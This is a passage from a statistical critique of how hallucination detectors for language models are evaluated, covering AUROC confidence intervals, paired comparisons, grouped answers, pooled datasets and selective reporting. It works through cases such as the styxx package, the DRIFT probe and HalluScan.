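
| Test examples | Half-width at AUROC 0.60 | At 0.80 | At 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100, balanced | 0.111 | 0.087 | 0.045 |
| 150, balanced | 0.090 | 0.071 | 0.036 |
| 500, balanced | 0.049 | 0.039 | 0.020 |
| 1,000, balanced | 0.035 | 0.027 | 0.014 |
| 2,000, balanced | 0.025 | 0.019 | 0.010 |
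| 1,000, of which 50 hallucinated | 0.085 | 0.075 | 0.042 |
| 1,000, of which 50 correct | 0.075 | 0.048 | 0.016 |

Halving the error takes four times as many examples. Confidence intervals are narrower for high AUROCs, but an AUROC of 0.95 measured on a balanced set of 100 examples is still compatible with a true value of 0.91.

The number of examples in the rarer class limits how precisely AUROC can be estimated. At an AUROC of 0.80, the 95% confidence interval has a half-width of 0.087 with 50 hallucinations and 50 correct answers. Adding 900 correct answers lowers it only to 0.075. Even an unlimited supply of correct answers would leave it at 0.074, because the variance of the hallucinations' win rates against correct answers is still divided by 50.

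Good models often produce test sets with few hallucinations. GPT-4's answers to the RAGTruth questions contain 48 hallucinations among 989. On those answers, the confidence interval for a detector with an AUROC of 0.80 would have a half-width of 0.076, about the same as on 130 examples split evenly between the classes. A benchmark maker who wants a narrower interval has to find and label more hallucinations. Discarding correct answers to balance the classes widens the interval, to a half-width of 0.089 with 48 answers of each kind.

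The last two rows of the table differ because the exponential assumption spreads the scores of hallucinated answers more widely than those of correct ones. If both kinds of score were normally distributed with the same spread, either imbalance would give a half-width of about 0.062 at an AUROC of 0.80 (own calculation). For a very unbalanced test set, calculating the win and loss rates from the actual scores is therefore better than relying on the shortcut. Whichever distribution applies, "1,000 examples" without the number of hallucinations could mean a half-width of 0.027 or 0.075.

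### Small test sets and scores near 1

All these intervals assume that the AUROC would follow a normal distribution if the test were repeated many times. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, checked how well that assumption works for evaluations of language models. They simulated tests of 3, 10, 30 and 100 questions with a known true accuracy and counted how often each kind of interval contained it. With 100 questions, the usual 95% interval contained it only 92.5% of the time, and with fewer questions it did so less often.

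Bootstrap intervals, which are calculated by redrawing the test examples with replacement many times and rescoring each draw, were also unreliable on small tests. So were the usual methods for comparing two models on the same questions and for handling questions that come in groups. For plain accuracy, Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson intervals or Bayesian methods, which were much more reliable.

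Bowyer and colleagues tested accuracy and the F1 score, so their 92.5% doesn't apply to AUROC. F1 is the closer parallel because it isn't a simple average over questions either, and its bootstrap intervals were also too narrow. Miller recommends the normal approximation for average scores on large evaluations and considers the bootstrap unnecessary unless the sampling scheme or the statistic is complicated. The two papers agree about tests with thousands of questions, but Bowyer and colleagues deliberately set no exact threshold for smaller ones. A half-width calculated for 100 answers is best treated as a minimum estimate of the uncertainty.

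Hanley and McNeil found in simulations that when the AUROC is near 1, estimates scatter further towards 0.5 than towards 1, so a symmetric interval is wrong at both ends. Their rule of thumb converts the test set into an equivalent number of independent pairs and requires at least five expected mistakes among them. At an AUROC of 0.95, 100 balanced examples are equivalent to about 92 pairs with 4.6 expected mistakes (own calculation), which is slightly too few.

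If the detector ranks every pair correctly, all win and loss rates equal 1 and the estimated standard error is zero. A bootstrap interval also has zero width, because every redrawn sample has an AUROC of 1. Hussain and Kantarcioglu report two such intervals, both from 1.00 to 1.00. Under the exponential assumption, a detector with a true AUROC of 0.88 has a 5% chance of a perfect score on ten answers of each kind, as does a detector with a true AUROC of 0.985 on 50 of each (own calculations). Reporting class counts is therefore even more important for a perfect score than for an ordinary one.

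### Two detectors on the same examples

Suppose a new detector scores 0.82 and an older one 0.80 on the same 500 examples, half of them hallucinated. Their standard errors are 0.0189 and 0.0198. The standard error of the difference is

SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × r × SE₁ × SE₂)

where *r* is the correlation between the two AUROC estimates. It is usually positive for detectors tested on the same examples, because an unusually easy sample raises both scores. The difference is therefore more precise than two separate intervals suggest. How much more precise depends on how similarly the two detectors rank the answers:

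| Correlation between the two AUROCs | 95% interval for the gain of 0.02 |
|---|---|
| 0 (separate test sets) | −0.034 to 0.074 |
| 0.5 | −0.018 to 0.058 |
| 0.8 | −0.004 to 0.044 |
| 0.9 | 0.003 to 0.037 |

The interval excludes zero only if the correlation is above about 0.86 (own calculation). Two versions of the same probe might reach that, but a probe and a judge model probably wouldn't. So for most pairs of detectors, 500 examples are too few to distinguish a gain of 0.02 from no gain.

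With a correlation of 0.9, the gain is distinguishable from zero even though the detectors' intervals, 0.80 ± 0.039 and 0.82 ± 0.037, mostly overlap. Checking whether the two intervals overlap is therefore not a valid test of the difference between the detectors.

Researchers can account for the correlation in several ways. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) supplies a table that converts the correlation between two sets of ratings into the correlation between their areas, assuming normal distributions. DeLong's test does not need this assumption. It calculates the difference between each answer's win or loss rate under one detector and its rate under the other. The squared standard error of the gain is the variance of these differences among the hallucinated answers divided by *m*, plus their variance among the correct answers divided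 by *n*.

The paired bootstrap gives much the same result by resampling. It redraws the test answers with replacement, calculates both detectors' AUROCs on the same redrawn answers and records the difference. By default, the R package *pROC* repeats this 2,000 times, preserving the original number of answers in each class. The standard deviation of the differences estimates the standard error of the gain.

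Both methods need the two detectors' scores for every answer. A reader who has just the two AUROCs and the class counts can compute only the interval in the first row of the table, which is the widest of the four. Publishing the scores, one number per answer for each detector, would solve this.

Both methods also assume that the two detectors were final before the test answers were used. Cross-validation, which uses overlapping training sets, breaks this assumption. In *Widespread use of invalid statistical tests in biomedical machine learning*, Zeng, Li and colleagues (2026) simulated comparisons between pairs of models that were equally good in expectation. When they ran DeLong's test on the scores from tenfold cross-validation, they got a false positive in 21% of cases instead of the intended 5%. With 30 repetitions of the cross-validation, the rate rose to 77%, because the test treated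 repeated scores from the same data as new evidence.

In *Sample size and power analysis for ROC AUC differences in diagnostic tests*, Emir, Can and colleagues (2026) calculated how many cases are needed to compare two medical tests on the same patients when one test has an AUROC of 0.80. To have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of 0.02, a study needs between 909 and 3,709 cases in each class, depending on how strongly the two tests' results correlate and whether they are continuous scores or ratings on a short scale. A gain of 0.10 needs only 36 to 142 cases per class. Continuous scores needed 24% to 53% fewer cases than ratings, which is a disadvantage for judge models that grade answers from 1 to 5.

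A balanced set of 500 examples has 250 in each class, well below the lowest figure for detecting a gain of 0.02. Miller gets a similar order of magnitude for average scores. In his example, the same 80% chance of detecting a three-point difference between two models requires 969 independent questions.

### Several answers to one question

The formula treats each answer as an independent draw, which isn't accurate for many test sets. RAGTruth's 2,700 test answers, for example, come from only 450 prompts. If a source text is confusing, all six answers to it may be hard to judge, and the test set then contains one hard case six times.

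Miller adapts a correction from the social sciences, the clustered standard error. It adds a term to the usual variance for each pair of answers in the same group, and the term is positive when both answers tend to fall on the same side of the average. The correction changes nothing if the answers in a group are unrelated, and it makes each group count as a single observation if they are perfectly correlated. On results from Anthropic's models, it made the standard error 3.05 times as large for DROP, which asks several questions about each passage. The factor was 1.88 for MGSM, which asks each mathematics question in several languages, and 1.10 for the reading test RACE-H.

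DROP is also one of the six sources of HaluBench. The factor of three applies to the average accuracy of a model that answers the questions, and a detector's AUROC may depend less on the choice of passage. But the factor shows that ignoring the groups can cause a large error.

If the win and loss rates of RAGTruth answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.5 (an invented value), the variance would be 1 + 5 × 0.5 = 3.5 times as large. The 2,700 answers would then give about as much precision as 770 independent ones, and the interval would be almost twice as wide as the one calculated from the formula.

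A bootstrap can account for the groups if it resamples whole questions, each with all its answers, instead of individual answers. Medical researchers do the same when one patient contributes several measurements. For the AUCs of MRI measurements on ovarian tumours, *Imaging-Based Pre-Operative Differentiation of Ovarian Tumours* resampled patients 1,000 times, each with all their lesions. The method needs a fair number of groups. In simulations by Bowyer and colleagues, intervals corrected for grouping were still too narrow on small tests.

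Grouping can also make an interval too wide. In the synthetic part of HaluEval and in TruthfulQA's reference answers, a question can contribute one true and one false answer. If a difficult topic raises the detector's scores for both, the false answer's higher score raises the AUROC and the true answer's higher score lowers it. These effects partly cancel, so an interval that ignores the pairing overstates the uncertainty. Since it isn't obvious in advance whether grouping will make an interval too narrow or too wide, a paper should state the number of questions as well as the number of answers. Miller recommends the same for average scores.

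### One AUROC for each dataset

A paper that tests a detector on 2,000 examples split evenly across ten datasets has 200 per dataset. At an AUROC of 0.80, the confidence interval for each dataset's result has a half-width of 0.061, compared with 0.019 for a single dataset of 2,000. Bowyer and colleagues argue that examples from different tasks in a large benchmark made up of many small tasks aren't drawn from one population, so the total number of examples can't justify the precision of any single result.

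A single AUROC over all 2,000 examples would not avoid the problem, because a pooled AUROC measures something else. Suppose two datasets have 1,000 answers each, with 900 hallucinations in the first and 100 in the second. A detector scores every answer in the first dataset 1 and every answer in the second 0. All answers within a dataset tie, so the AUROC is 0.50 on each, but the pooled AUROC is 0.90.

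Pooling the datasets gives 1,000 hallucinated and 1,000 correct answers, which form a million pairs. In 810,000 of them, the hallucinated answer comes from the first dataset and the correct one from the second, and the score ranks them correctly. In another 180,000, both answers come from the same dataset and tie. The remaining 10,000 pairs are in the wrong order. The pooled AUROC is

(810,000 + ½ × 180,000) / 1,000,000 = 0.90

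This score reflects only which dataset an answer comes from, not whether the answer is hallucinated. A real detector could identify the dataset from the answers' length, topic or layout.

The effect also arises within a single dataset. In RAGTruth, Mistral's 7B model hallucinated in 66% of its answers and GPT-4 in 14%. A score based only on which of these two models wrote the answer would have an AUROC of 0.77 on their combined answers and 0.50 on either model's alone (own calculation). A probe or judge that is sensitive to writing style could score answers partly by which model wrote them, even if nobody intended it to. Papers should therefore give the base rate for every dataset and, where several models wrote the answers, for every model.

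Pooling can also make a good detector look weak. Suppose a detector ranks all pairs correctly on each of two balanced datasets of equal size, but its scores run from 0.1 to 0.2 on the first and from 0.8 to 0.9 on the second. Every correct answer in the second dataset outscores every hallucination in the first, so the pooled AUROC is 0.75. This loss matters to a user who wants one threshold for both kinds of text, so the pooled figure is informative. A report should also give the AUROC for each dataset, because 0.75 alone can't show whether the detector ranks badly or merely needs a different threshold for each dataset.

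### Checking a published interval against the stated sizes

If a paper reports both an interval and the number of examples, a reader can check whether they are consistent. The paper by Hussain and Kantarcioglu allows this check for its main results, because it gives intervals for them and class counts for every dataset. It describes holding out a fifth of each dataset for testing, so the intervals should reflect that number of examples.

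They fit the whole datasets instead (own calculations):

| Result | Reported interval | Expected from the whole dataset | Expected from a fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAPLMA on TruthfulQA, 0.751 | 0.727 to 0.773 | 0.727 to 0.775 (1,634 examples) | 0.70 to 0.80 (327 examples) |
| DRIFT on HaluBench, 0.915 | 0.889 to 0.938 | 0.889 to 0.941 (500 examples) | 0.86 to 0.97 (100 examples) |

DRIFT is Hussain and Kantarcioglu's own probe. The paper gives seven more intervals for scores below 1, and the half-width of each is within 0.003 of what the formula gives for the whole dataset. With a fifth of the examples, every interval would be more than twice as wide. The errors from the formula's approximations are far too small to explain that gap.

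The appendices don't resolve the discrepancy. According to one, the bootstrap redrew "the test set" 1,000 times. Another puts the full RAGTruth training set at 400 examples, which leaves 100 of the 500 for testing. A third describes 250 labelled examples as roughly 15% of the TruthfulQA training set. That is correct if the training set is the whole dataset of 1,634 examples. If it is four-fifths of the dataset, 250 examples would be 19%.

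The intervals may rest on cross-validated scores, in which every example serves as a test example once. The reported AUROCs would then be sound, but the description of the split would be wrong for these results. The intervals may instead include examples the probes were trained on, which would be worse. This seems unlikely for DRIFT. With 49,164 features and only 400 training examples, its classifier would probably rank its own training data almost perfectly, yet its AUROC on RAGTruth is 0.47. All of this is inference from the printed numbers, and only the paper's code or individual scores could confirm it.

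The main HaluBench result would hold even with 100 test examples, because the lower end of DRIFT's interval would be 0.86, above the minimum of 0.80 that Hussain and Kantarcioglu require before they call a high score validated. Their threshold for suspicious scores is more sensitive to sample size. They flag a method if its AUROC is within 0.05 of what a comparison of the answers' wording achieves, and they chose 0.05 because it exceeds their average interval half-width of 0.024. With a fifth of the data, that half-width would be about 0.054, larger than the threshold.

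The test size also matters for the paper's comparison of probes on TruthfulQA. SAPLMA scored 0.751 and DRIFT 0.729, and the paper calls them statistically indistinguishable because their intervals overlap. If both scores rest on all 1,634 answers, the confidence interval for the 0.022 gap would exclude zero once the correlation between the two AUROCs exceeded about 0.58. Two probes that read the same model's activations could well be that correlated. With 327 answers, the correlation would have to exceed about 0.92 (own calculations). A paired test on the stored scores would show whether the gap is significant, without rerunning the model.

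On RAGTruth, the test size determines whether the best method that needs no hallucination labels can be distinguished from chance. This method, a probe trained on deliberately corrupted answers, has an AUROC of 0.571. The sample has 153 answers in one class and 347 in the other. If the AUROC was computed on all 500, its confidence interval has a half-width of about 0.055 and excludes 0.50. If it was computed on 100, the half-width is about 0.12 and the interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 0.69. The paper states in one passage that this method exceeds chance and in another that no method does so significantly.

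Even 500 examples leave some doubt, because 0.571 was picked from the RAGTruth results that the paper lists for 21 methods. If all 21 were guessing independently, the chance that at least one would reach 0.571 is about 11% with 500 examples and about 94% with 100 (own calculation).

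## What does a results table that declares its failures tell a reader?

The Python package styxx shows what a reader can do with a results table that includes failures. Its maker, a group publishing as fathom-lab, offers it as a hallucination detector that runs on an ordinary processor without calling a language model. In April 2026, the package page for version 5.0.0 listed the maker's own AUCs on eight datasets, each averaged over seeds 31, 47 and 83, with a sample size of "n=150/dataset". It marked the two lowest as "published failure". The page for version 6.1.0, from the same month, repeats the table. Both pages refer readers to the project's changelog for details, and to a paper, *Cognometry v0*, that the maker deposited in the open repository Zenodo.

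The detector is a logistic regression, which converts a weighted sum of an answer's features into a probability. Some of its nine features measure novelty, presumably how much of the answer is absent from a reference text. Others come from natural language inference (NLI), in which a separate model estimates whether one text supports or contradicts another.

| Dataset | Reported AUC | Maker's note | 95% interval from three runs |
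|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval, questions | 0.998 ± 0.001 | near-perfect | 0.996 to 1.000 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.994 ± 0.006 | near-perfect | 0.979 to 1.009 |
| RAGTruth part of HaluBench | 0.807 ± 0.043 | new | 0.70 to 0.91 |
| PubMedQA part of HaluBench | 0.719 ± 0.051 | new | 0.59 to 0.85 |
| HaluEval, dialogues | 0.676 ± 0.037 | NLI lift | 0.58 to 0.77 |
| HaluEval, summaries | 0.643 ± 0.060 | NLI lift | 0.49 to 0.79 |
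| FinanceBench part of HaluBench | 0.492 ± 0.026 | published failure | 0.43 to 0.56 |
| DROP part of HaluBench | 0.424 ± 0.080 | published failure | 0.23 to 0.62 |

The last column is an own calculation. It assumes that the ± is a standard deviation and that the three runs are independent.

### What the low scores make possible

The headline on the 5.0.0 page is an AUC of 0.998 on HaluEval's questions, and a line further down adds 0.994 on TruthfulQA. Those two scores average 0.996, while all eight average 0.719 and the six without the declared failures average 0.806 (own calculations). Leaving out the two failures would explain only 0.09 of the 0.28 gap between the highlighted scores and the overall average. The rest comes from leaving out the four middling scores.

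An average over eight datasets doesn't predict the result for any particular user, so the separate rows are more useful. Someone who wants to check answers about company accounts can see that the detector did no better than guessing on FinanceBench. For a system that answers from retrieved documents, the RAGTruth score of 0.807 is a better guide than the HaluEval score of 0.998, because only HaluEval's errors were made on request.

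The page gives no rule for calling a score a failure. Below the table, the maker counts five of the eight datasets with an AUC above 0.65. By that cut-off, the score of 0.643 on summaries is a third failure, but its row has the note "NLI lift", which presumably means that the NLI features raised the score. The count would be six with a cut-off of 0.60 and four with 0.70.

The maker was stricter with another of its detectors, which looks for overconfident wording. According to the styxx page of about June 2026, the maker set a minimum AUC of 0.70 in advance, measured 0.571 to 0.604 on new examples, and reported that the test had failed. Setting the minimum beforehand prevents a maker from deciding afterwards which low scores count as failures.

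The table also omits COVID-QA, one of HaluBench's six parts, without explanation. The maker reports four of the other parts under HaluBench's name and the fifth, HaluEval's questions, separately. The maker may never have tested on COVID-QA, so the omission isn't evidence of a hidden failure, but readers can't tell whether the maker skipped the test or left out the result.

### Errors in numbers and copied phrases

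DROP requires short spans from a passage, and FinanceBench requires arithmetic. The maker attributes both failures to the novelty and NLI features, which the 5.0.0 page describes as "structurally blind" to errors of these types.

Suppose a passage mentions field goals of 23 and 45 yards, and the question asks for the longer one. Both numbers are in the passage, so a feature that checks for words that aren't in the passage treats the right answer, 45, and the wrong answer, 23, alike. An NLI model may also accept 23, because the passage mentions a 23-yard field goal. If the question instead asks by what percentage a company's profit grew, the right figure may not appear in the accounts. Right and wrong percentages would then both be new, and a detector would have to do the calculation to tell them apart.

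One comparison in the table supports this explanation. Ravi and colleagues built the DROP, FinanceBench and PubMedQA parts of HaluBench by having GPT-4o alter correct answers. The detector scored 0.719 on PubMedQA, so it can recognise at least some altered answers. Separate AUCs for numerical, span and other errors would test the explanation directly, but the page doesn't include them.

Uninformative features would produce an AUC of 0.5, so they alone can't explain a score below chance. A true AUC below 0.5 on DROP would require some feature to mislead the detector, for example because the wrong answers repeat the passage more closely than the right ones. A logistic regression trained on DROP would normally learn to reverse that feature's weight, so a true AUC of 0.424 would suggest that the weights came mainly from other datasets.

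### What "± 0.080" and "n=150" leave open

The maker describes the results on DROP and FinanceBench as below chance, but the three-run intervals for both include 0.5. If the ± is a standard error instead of a standard deviation, the DROP interval is wider, from 0.08 to 0.77. The interval for summaries also just includes 0.5, so by this measure the detector is not clearly better than chance on three of the eight datasets. The other five intervals are entirely above 0.5.

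A reader who knew what "n=150" counts could reach a firmer conclusion about whether the detector ranks DROP's answers backwards or merely guesses. If each seed tested the same detector on a different set of 150 answers, half of them hallucinated, Hanley and McNeil's formula would give an interval of 0.37 to 0.48 for the average, which excludes 0.5. If each seed instead held out a fifth of 150 answers for testing, the interval would be 0.30 to 0.54, which includes 0.5 (own calculations).

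It could mean 150 answers in total, some of them for training, or 150 test answers for each seed. It could also mean 150 questions, each with a correct and a hallucinated answer. The 6.1.0 page gives some support to the last reading for HaluEval. It describes a "300-pair eval" that took a rival detector about 33 seconds at about 120 milliseconds per check, or roughly 275 checks. That would fit 300 answers to 150 questions, but it doesn't show how many of those answers trained the classifier.

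The spread between seeds also allows a rough check on the size of the test sets. If the spread came only from the random choice of test answers, the six lower scores would fit balanced test sets of about 100 answers, with anything from about 40 to 200 plausible (own calculation). The test sets could be larger if the trained classifiers also differed between seeds.

The class balance is missing too. In the RAGTruth part of HaluBench, 17.8% of the answers are hallucinated, so 150 answers drawn at random would include about 27 hallucinations. A single run with an AUC of 0.807 would then have a 95% interval of about ±0.10, compared with ±0.07 for a balanced test set (own calculation).

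The styxx 6.1.0 page reports an AUC on HaluEval's questions of 0.998 ± 0.001 in the main table and 0.997 ± 0.003 in a comparison with rivals. The difference is negligible, since with 75 answers of each kind, a single hallucination ranked below every correct answer lowers the AUC by 0.013. But both entries list the same three seeds and the same sample size of 150, so the same code on the same data should have given the same result. Something else must have changed, such as the split or the set of features.

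The reported speed suggests that the features may have differed. According to the 6.1.0 page, the detector scored all 300 pairs in about 0.1 seconds, or a third of a millisecond each. The nine-feature version needs an NLI model with about 184 million parameters, which could hardly run that fast on an ordinary processor. Either the maker computed the NLI features beforehand and left that time out, or it timed a version without them. If it timed a version without them, the speed and perhaps the 0.997 would belong to a different detector from the one in the main table.

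TruthfulQA has no source documents, and the page doesn't state what the detector used as its reference text. If the detector was given a correct answer to compare with, the task was much easier. For example, the maker's detector of deceptive wording had an AUC of 0.59 on TruthfulQA without a reference, while a second version that compared each response with the correct answer reached 0.82.

The maker also claims that its numbers hold whichever language model wrote the answer. The table can't support this, because it has no separate scores for different models. RAGTruth contains answers from six models, so it would be a good dataset for testing the claim.

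### The comparisons with rival detectors

The 5.0.0 page compares the detector with several rivals in a column headed "HaluEval-QA". None of the rivals' figures comes from that dataset:

| Detector | Figure given | Dataset |
|---|---|---|
| styxx | AUC 0.998 | HaluEval, questions |
| Lynx-70B | 87.4% accuracy | HaluBench |
| Vectara's HHEM-2.1 | 76.6% balanced accuracy | AggreFact |
| Cleanlab's TLM | AUC 0.812 | TriviaQA |

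According to the page, no competitor in the table claims an AUC above 0.99 on HaluEval's questions either. This is true only because the table has no HaluEval AUC for any competitor. Balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on hallucinated and on correct answers, also differs from AUC because it depends on a threshold, while AUC covers all thresholds.

The maker accuses Lynx's developers of avoiding the comparison by reporting accuracy on their own benchmark, HaluBench. But the maker tested its own detector on four parts of HaluBench, so a rough comparison is possible. For a judge that returns only PASS or FAIL, AUROC equals accuracy if half the answers are hallucinated, as about half of HaluBench's are. Lynx's accuracy of 87.4% therefore corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.87. The maker's four HaluBench scores average 0.61 (own calculation).

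This comparison doesn't establish that Lynx is better overall. Lynx's accuracy covers all of HaluBench, whose parts differ in size and include the HaluEval questions that the maker's detector ranks almost perfectly. Still, the comparison is fairer than setting 87.4% on HaluBench beside 0.998 on HaluEval.

Version 6.1.0 improved the comparison by marking the rivals without published results on HaluEval's questions and adding the maker's own run of one of them, HHEM-2.1-Open. HHEM checks whether a text is consistent with its source. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes its output as a probability, with 0 for a hallucination and 1 for factual consistency. On the same three seeds and split, HHEM-2.1-Open had an AUC of 0.764 ± 0.032, against 0.997 ± 0.003 for the maker's detector. The three-run interval for HHEM is about 0.68 to 0.84 (own calculation), so variation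 between seeds can't explain the gap of 0.233.

Training on the benchmark might explain part of it. The maker labels its own score "3-seed CV", meaning cross-validation. If the training data came from HaluEval, the classifier was trained on wrong answers that ChatGPT wrote under the same instructions as those in the test. HHEM came ready-made, with no further training mentioned on the page. The maker calls the methodology identical, which is accurate for the seeds and test examples but perhaps not for how the two detectors were prepared.

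Fitting a logistic regression to HHEM's score alone wouldn't remove this advantage, because rescaling a single score doesn't change its AUC. The maker could train its own classifier on the other seven datasets and test it on HaluEval, or could compare its detector with a similar one also trained on HaluEval. *HALT-RAG* (2025) describes such a detector, which combines two ready-made NLI models with simple features of the wording and trains a small classifier for each HaluEval task. The paper reports using five-fold cross-validation for training.

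The answer format could also affect HHEM's result, because HaluEval's answers can be as short as "Highway 70" and a model that checks statements against a source may do better with a full sentence. The maker published the script for the rerun, so others can check what text HHEM received. The result applies only to the open version, which Vectara's *Hallucination Detection* distinguishes from the commercial version that Vectara uses for its public leaderboard.

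The maker was open about the detector's own failures but still made a mistaken claim about rivals. On the 5.0.0 page, it also reports an AUC of 0.976 for another of the package's detectors on XSTest, a benchmark for refusals, and claims this is the first public AUC on that benchmark. The 6.1.0 page lists seven earlier XSTest AUCs from IBM's Granite Guardian paper, two of them higher than 0.976. There, the maker drops the claim to be first without mentioning that it had made it. It also cautions that the earlier scores come from a different version of XSTest and aren't directly comparable.

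### The project's page in November 2026

The eight-dataset table and the comparison with HHEM were still on the package page around June. By November 2026, the page for styxx 8.0.3 had a much shorter entry for the hallucination detector. It lists 0.998 ± 0.001 and 0.994 ± 0.006, followed by the two failures, 0.424 and 0.492. The maker had promised fixes in April, but these scores are unchanged.

The page no longer includes the four middling scores, the rivals' table or the ± values for the failures. The four remaining scores happen to average 0.727, close to the 0.719 average for all eight. But readers can't find the RAGTruth score, which is probably the most useful one for systems that answer from documents, or work out how uncertain the DROP score is.

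The November page is more cautious, listing the detector among tools that measure how a text sounds and warning that they can't verify facts. If wording alone is enough for an AUC of 0.998, the score may depend on how HaluEval's wrong answers were written. The page also says that the detector looks names up on Wikipedia by default, although the 5.0.0 page advertised that the detector needed no network. If the April tests used these lookups, the same seeds might not reproduce the scores, because Wikipedia changes.

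The page's second section, headed "what failed", covers the project's other instruments. One of them checks whether an AI agent's summary of a code change matches the change itself. The maker had claimed that it made no false accusations, which was true on 80 code changes from the project's own history and 24 summaries written by agents. When the maker repeated the test after its own data had grown, the instrument made four accusations, all false. The maker then set a minimum precision of 0.95 and ran the instrument on 71,016 code changes collected by others. A panel upheld only 23 of 100 sampled accusations. The maker withdrew the claim and now reports the failed test in the short description of styxx on the package index.

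Other results weakened under further testing. The detector of deceptive wording had an AUC of 0.956 on the kind of data it was trained on, but 0.59 on TruthfulQA. The maker withdrew a headline finding about how similarly six language models represent concepts after tracing a fault in how it had read their activations. An earlier styxx page stated that a prediction in the maker's position paper "held all the way", but according to the November page, an erratum of 21 June limited or refuted the paper's central claims.

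This record is a reason to believe the low scores, since a maker gains little by inventing failures, and perhaps to expect the maker to report other failures. It is weaker support for the high scores. A mistake in the evaluation, such as putting related questions in both the training and test sets, could raise the HaluEval score to 0.998 and still leave the DROP score at 0.424. The code-change instrument also looked faultless on the first examples, before it failed on later examples from the maker's own data and then on outside data. The November page reports no test of the hallucination detector with a minimum score set in advance.

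A rerun by another group would be the most direct check. The maker invites such reruns and promises to record those that don't match its results, but in November 2026 its replication ledger had no entries from outside the lab.

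## How do omitted failures distort comparisons between detectors?

Leaving out styxx's two declared failures would raise its average AUC from 0.72 to 0.81. A reader who then compared styxx with a detector that had every score published would overestimate styxx's relative performance by 0.09 AUC.

Failures can also disappear even when nobody deletes a row. Some AUCs can't be computed, and reversing a detector's scores turns an AUC below 0.5 into one above it. Researchers can use the test labels to choose a model's best layer, and a competing detector can score low because it was rerun poorly.

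### Datasets chosen after the results

Suppose the makers of detectors A and B each run both detectors on the same eight datasets (invented numbers):

| Detector | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
| B | 0.72 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.75 |

A's maker publishes results only for datasets 1 to 3, where A averages 0.84 and B averages 0.70. B's maker publishes results only for datasets 6 to 8, where B averages 0.84 and A averages 0.70. Each paper correctly reports a lead of 0.14 for its own detector, although the two detectors perform equally over all eight datasets.

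A and B have real strengths on different datasets, but selection can also produce a lead from chance alone. Suppose both detectors have a true AUC of 0.80 on every dataset, each test set has 100 balanced answers, and the two AUCs have a correlation of 0.5. If each maker publishes the three datasets with its largest leads, each will report an average lead of about 0.04. There is a 71% chance that both makers can find three datasets on which their own detector scores higher (own calculations).

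This kind of selection rarely leaves a public record. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) documented a case on Chatbot Arena, which ranks language models by users' votes between pairs of answers. Some developers could test several unreleased models privately and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 private variants before it released Llama 4. If 27 variants were equally good, the highest score would be about two standard deviations above their true value (own calculation), although new votes after release would remove that advantage. The study covers chatbots, so it doesn't show how often developers of hallucination detectors select results.

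A paper can also test some models on fewer datasets than others. Hussain and Kantarcioglu tested their probe, DRIFT, on six datasets with Llama-3.3-70B, then on only TruthfulQA and HaluBench with eleven more models. Apart from HaluEval, which they discount because of how it was built, these are the two datasets on which DRIFT scores highest (0.73 and 0.91). The eleven-model test leaves out RAGTruth, where DRIFT scores 0.47.

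An appendix justifies the choice by describing TruthfulQA and HaluBench as the two datasets in which the model writes its own answers. The main text instead classifies TruthfulQA as a dataset with supplied answers and names RAGTruth as the primary test of a model's own writing. The paper does disclose the failure on RAGTruth in its main table, but it gives a twelve-model average for HaluBench (0.879) and none for RAGTruth.

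### AUCs that cannot be computed

*HalluScan* tests six detectors on the answers of four small language models to 50 questions each from TruthfulQA, Natural Questions and ARC-Challenge, a set of multiple-choice school science questions. This makes 72 settings. Eighteen have no AUROC because three of the models made no mistakes on ARC-Challenge, so all their answers have the same label. The paper explains this and ranks the other 54 settings.

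The 18 gaps in the table aren't detector failures, but they leave out how often a detector raises false alarms on 150 correct answers, which users need to know. Computing the false positive rate at a fixed threshold doesn't require any hallucinations, so the table could have reported that rate in the gaps.

The five hallucinations on ARC-Challenge all come from one model, SmolLM2. Self-consistency, which measures how much five sampled answers agree, has an AUROC of 0.778 on SmolLM2's 50 answers and 0.932 on the answers of all four models together. By these figures, the hallucinations score higher than SmolLM2's correct answers in 78% of pairs and higher than the other models' correct answers in about 98% (own calculation). The combined AUROC may therefore be higher partly because SmolLM2 answers less consistently than the other models, whether or not it is right.

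HalluScan reports a bootstrap interval of 0.883 to 0.976 for this score and advises caution because the sample contains only five hallucinations. Hanley and McNeil's formula gives an interval of about ±0.15, which is roughly three times as wide (own calculation). Neither method is reliable with so few hallucinations.

Four of the five highest AUROCs in the ranking come from TruthfulQA, where the models hallucinated in 186 of 200 answers. HalluScan argues that this 93% base rate makes the scores more robust because it supplies many hallucinations. However, the rarer class limits precision, and the four models gave only 14 correct answers in total. If a model gave four correct answers, each would account for a quarter of the pairs used to calculate its AUROC.

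The two lowest AUROCs, 0.307 and 0.333, also come from TruthfulQA, as expected if small samples scatter the scores in both directions. If the detectors were purely guessing in all 24 TruthfulQA settings, with four correct answers in each and independent errors, the highest AUROC would still average about 0.8 (own calculation). The top score, 0.915 for self-consistency on Qwen2.5-1.5B's answers, is well above that. The next two TruthfulQA scores, 0.859 and 0.842, are much weaker evidence that the detectors do better than guessing.

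HalluScan's main ranking pools all 600 answers, which removes the gaps but mixes datasets with base rates of 93%, 74% and 2.5%. In about 87% of the pairs of one hallucinated and one correct answer, the two come from different datasets (own calculation), so a detector can score well by telling the datasets apart. Self-evaluation, in which the model rates its own answer, ranks first with 0.688, compared with 0.638 for self-consistency, and HalluScan recommends it as the default.

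Self-consistency does better than self-evaluation on two of the three datasets. Its average over the nine settings in which each detector has an AUROC is also higher, at 0.686 against 0.627. The single ARC-Challenge setting, to which HalluScan attributes this reversal, can't be the whole explanation, because without it self-consistency would still average 0.674 and self-evaluation at most 0.657 (own calculation from the published ranking).

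### Scores reversed after the evaluation

Reversing a detector's scores is legitimate if its developers choose the direction on separate labelled data before testing. If they use the test labels to choose it, the reported AUC can't fall below 0.5. A detector that assigns random scores to 100 answers, half of them hallucinated, would then average an AUC of about 0.55 (own calculation).

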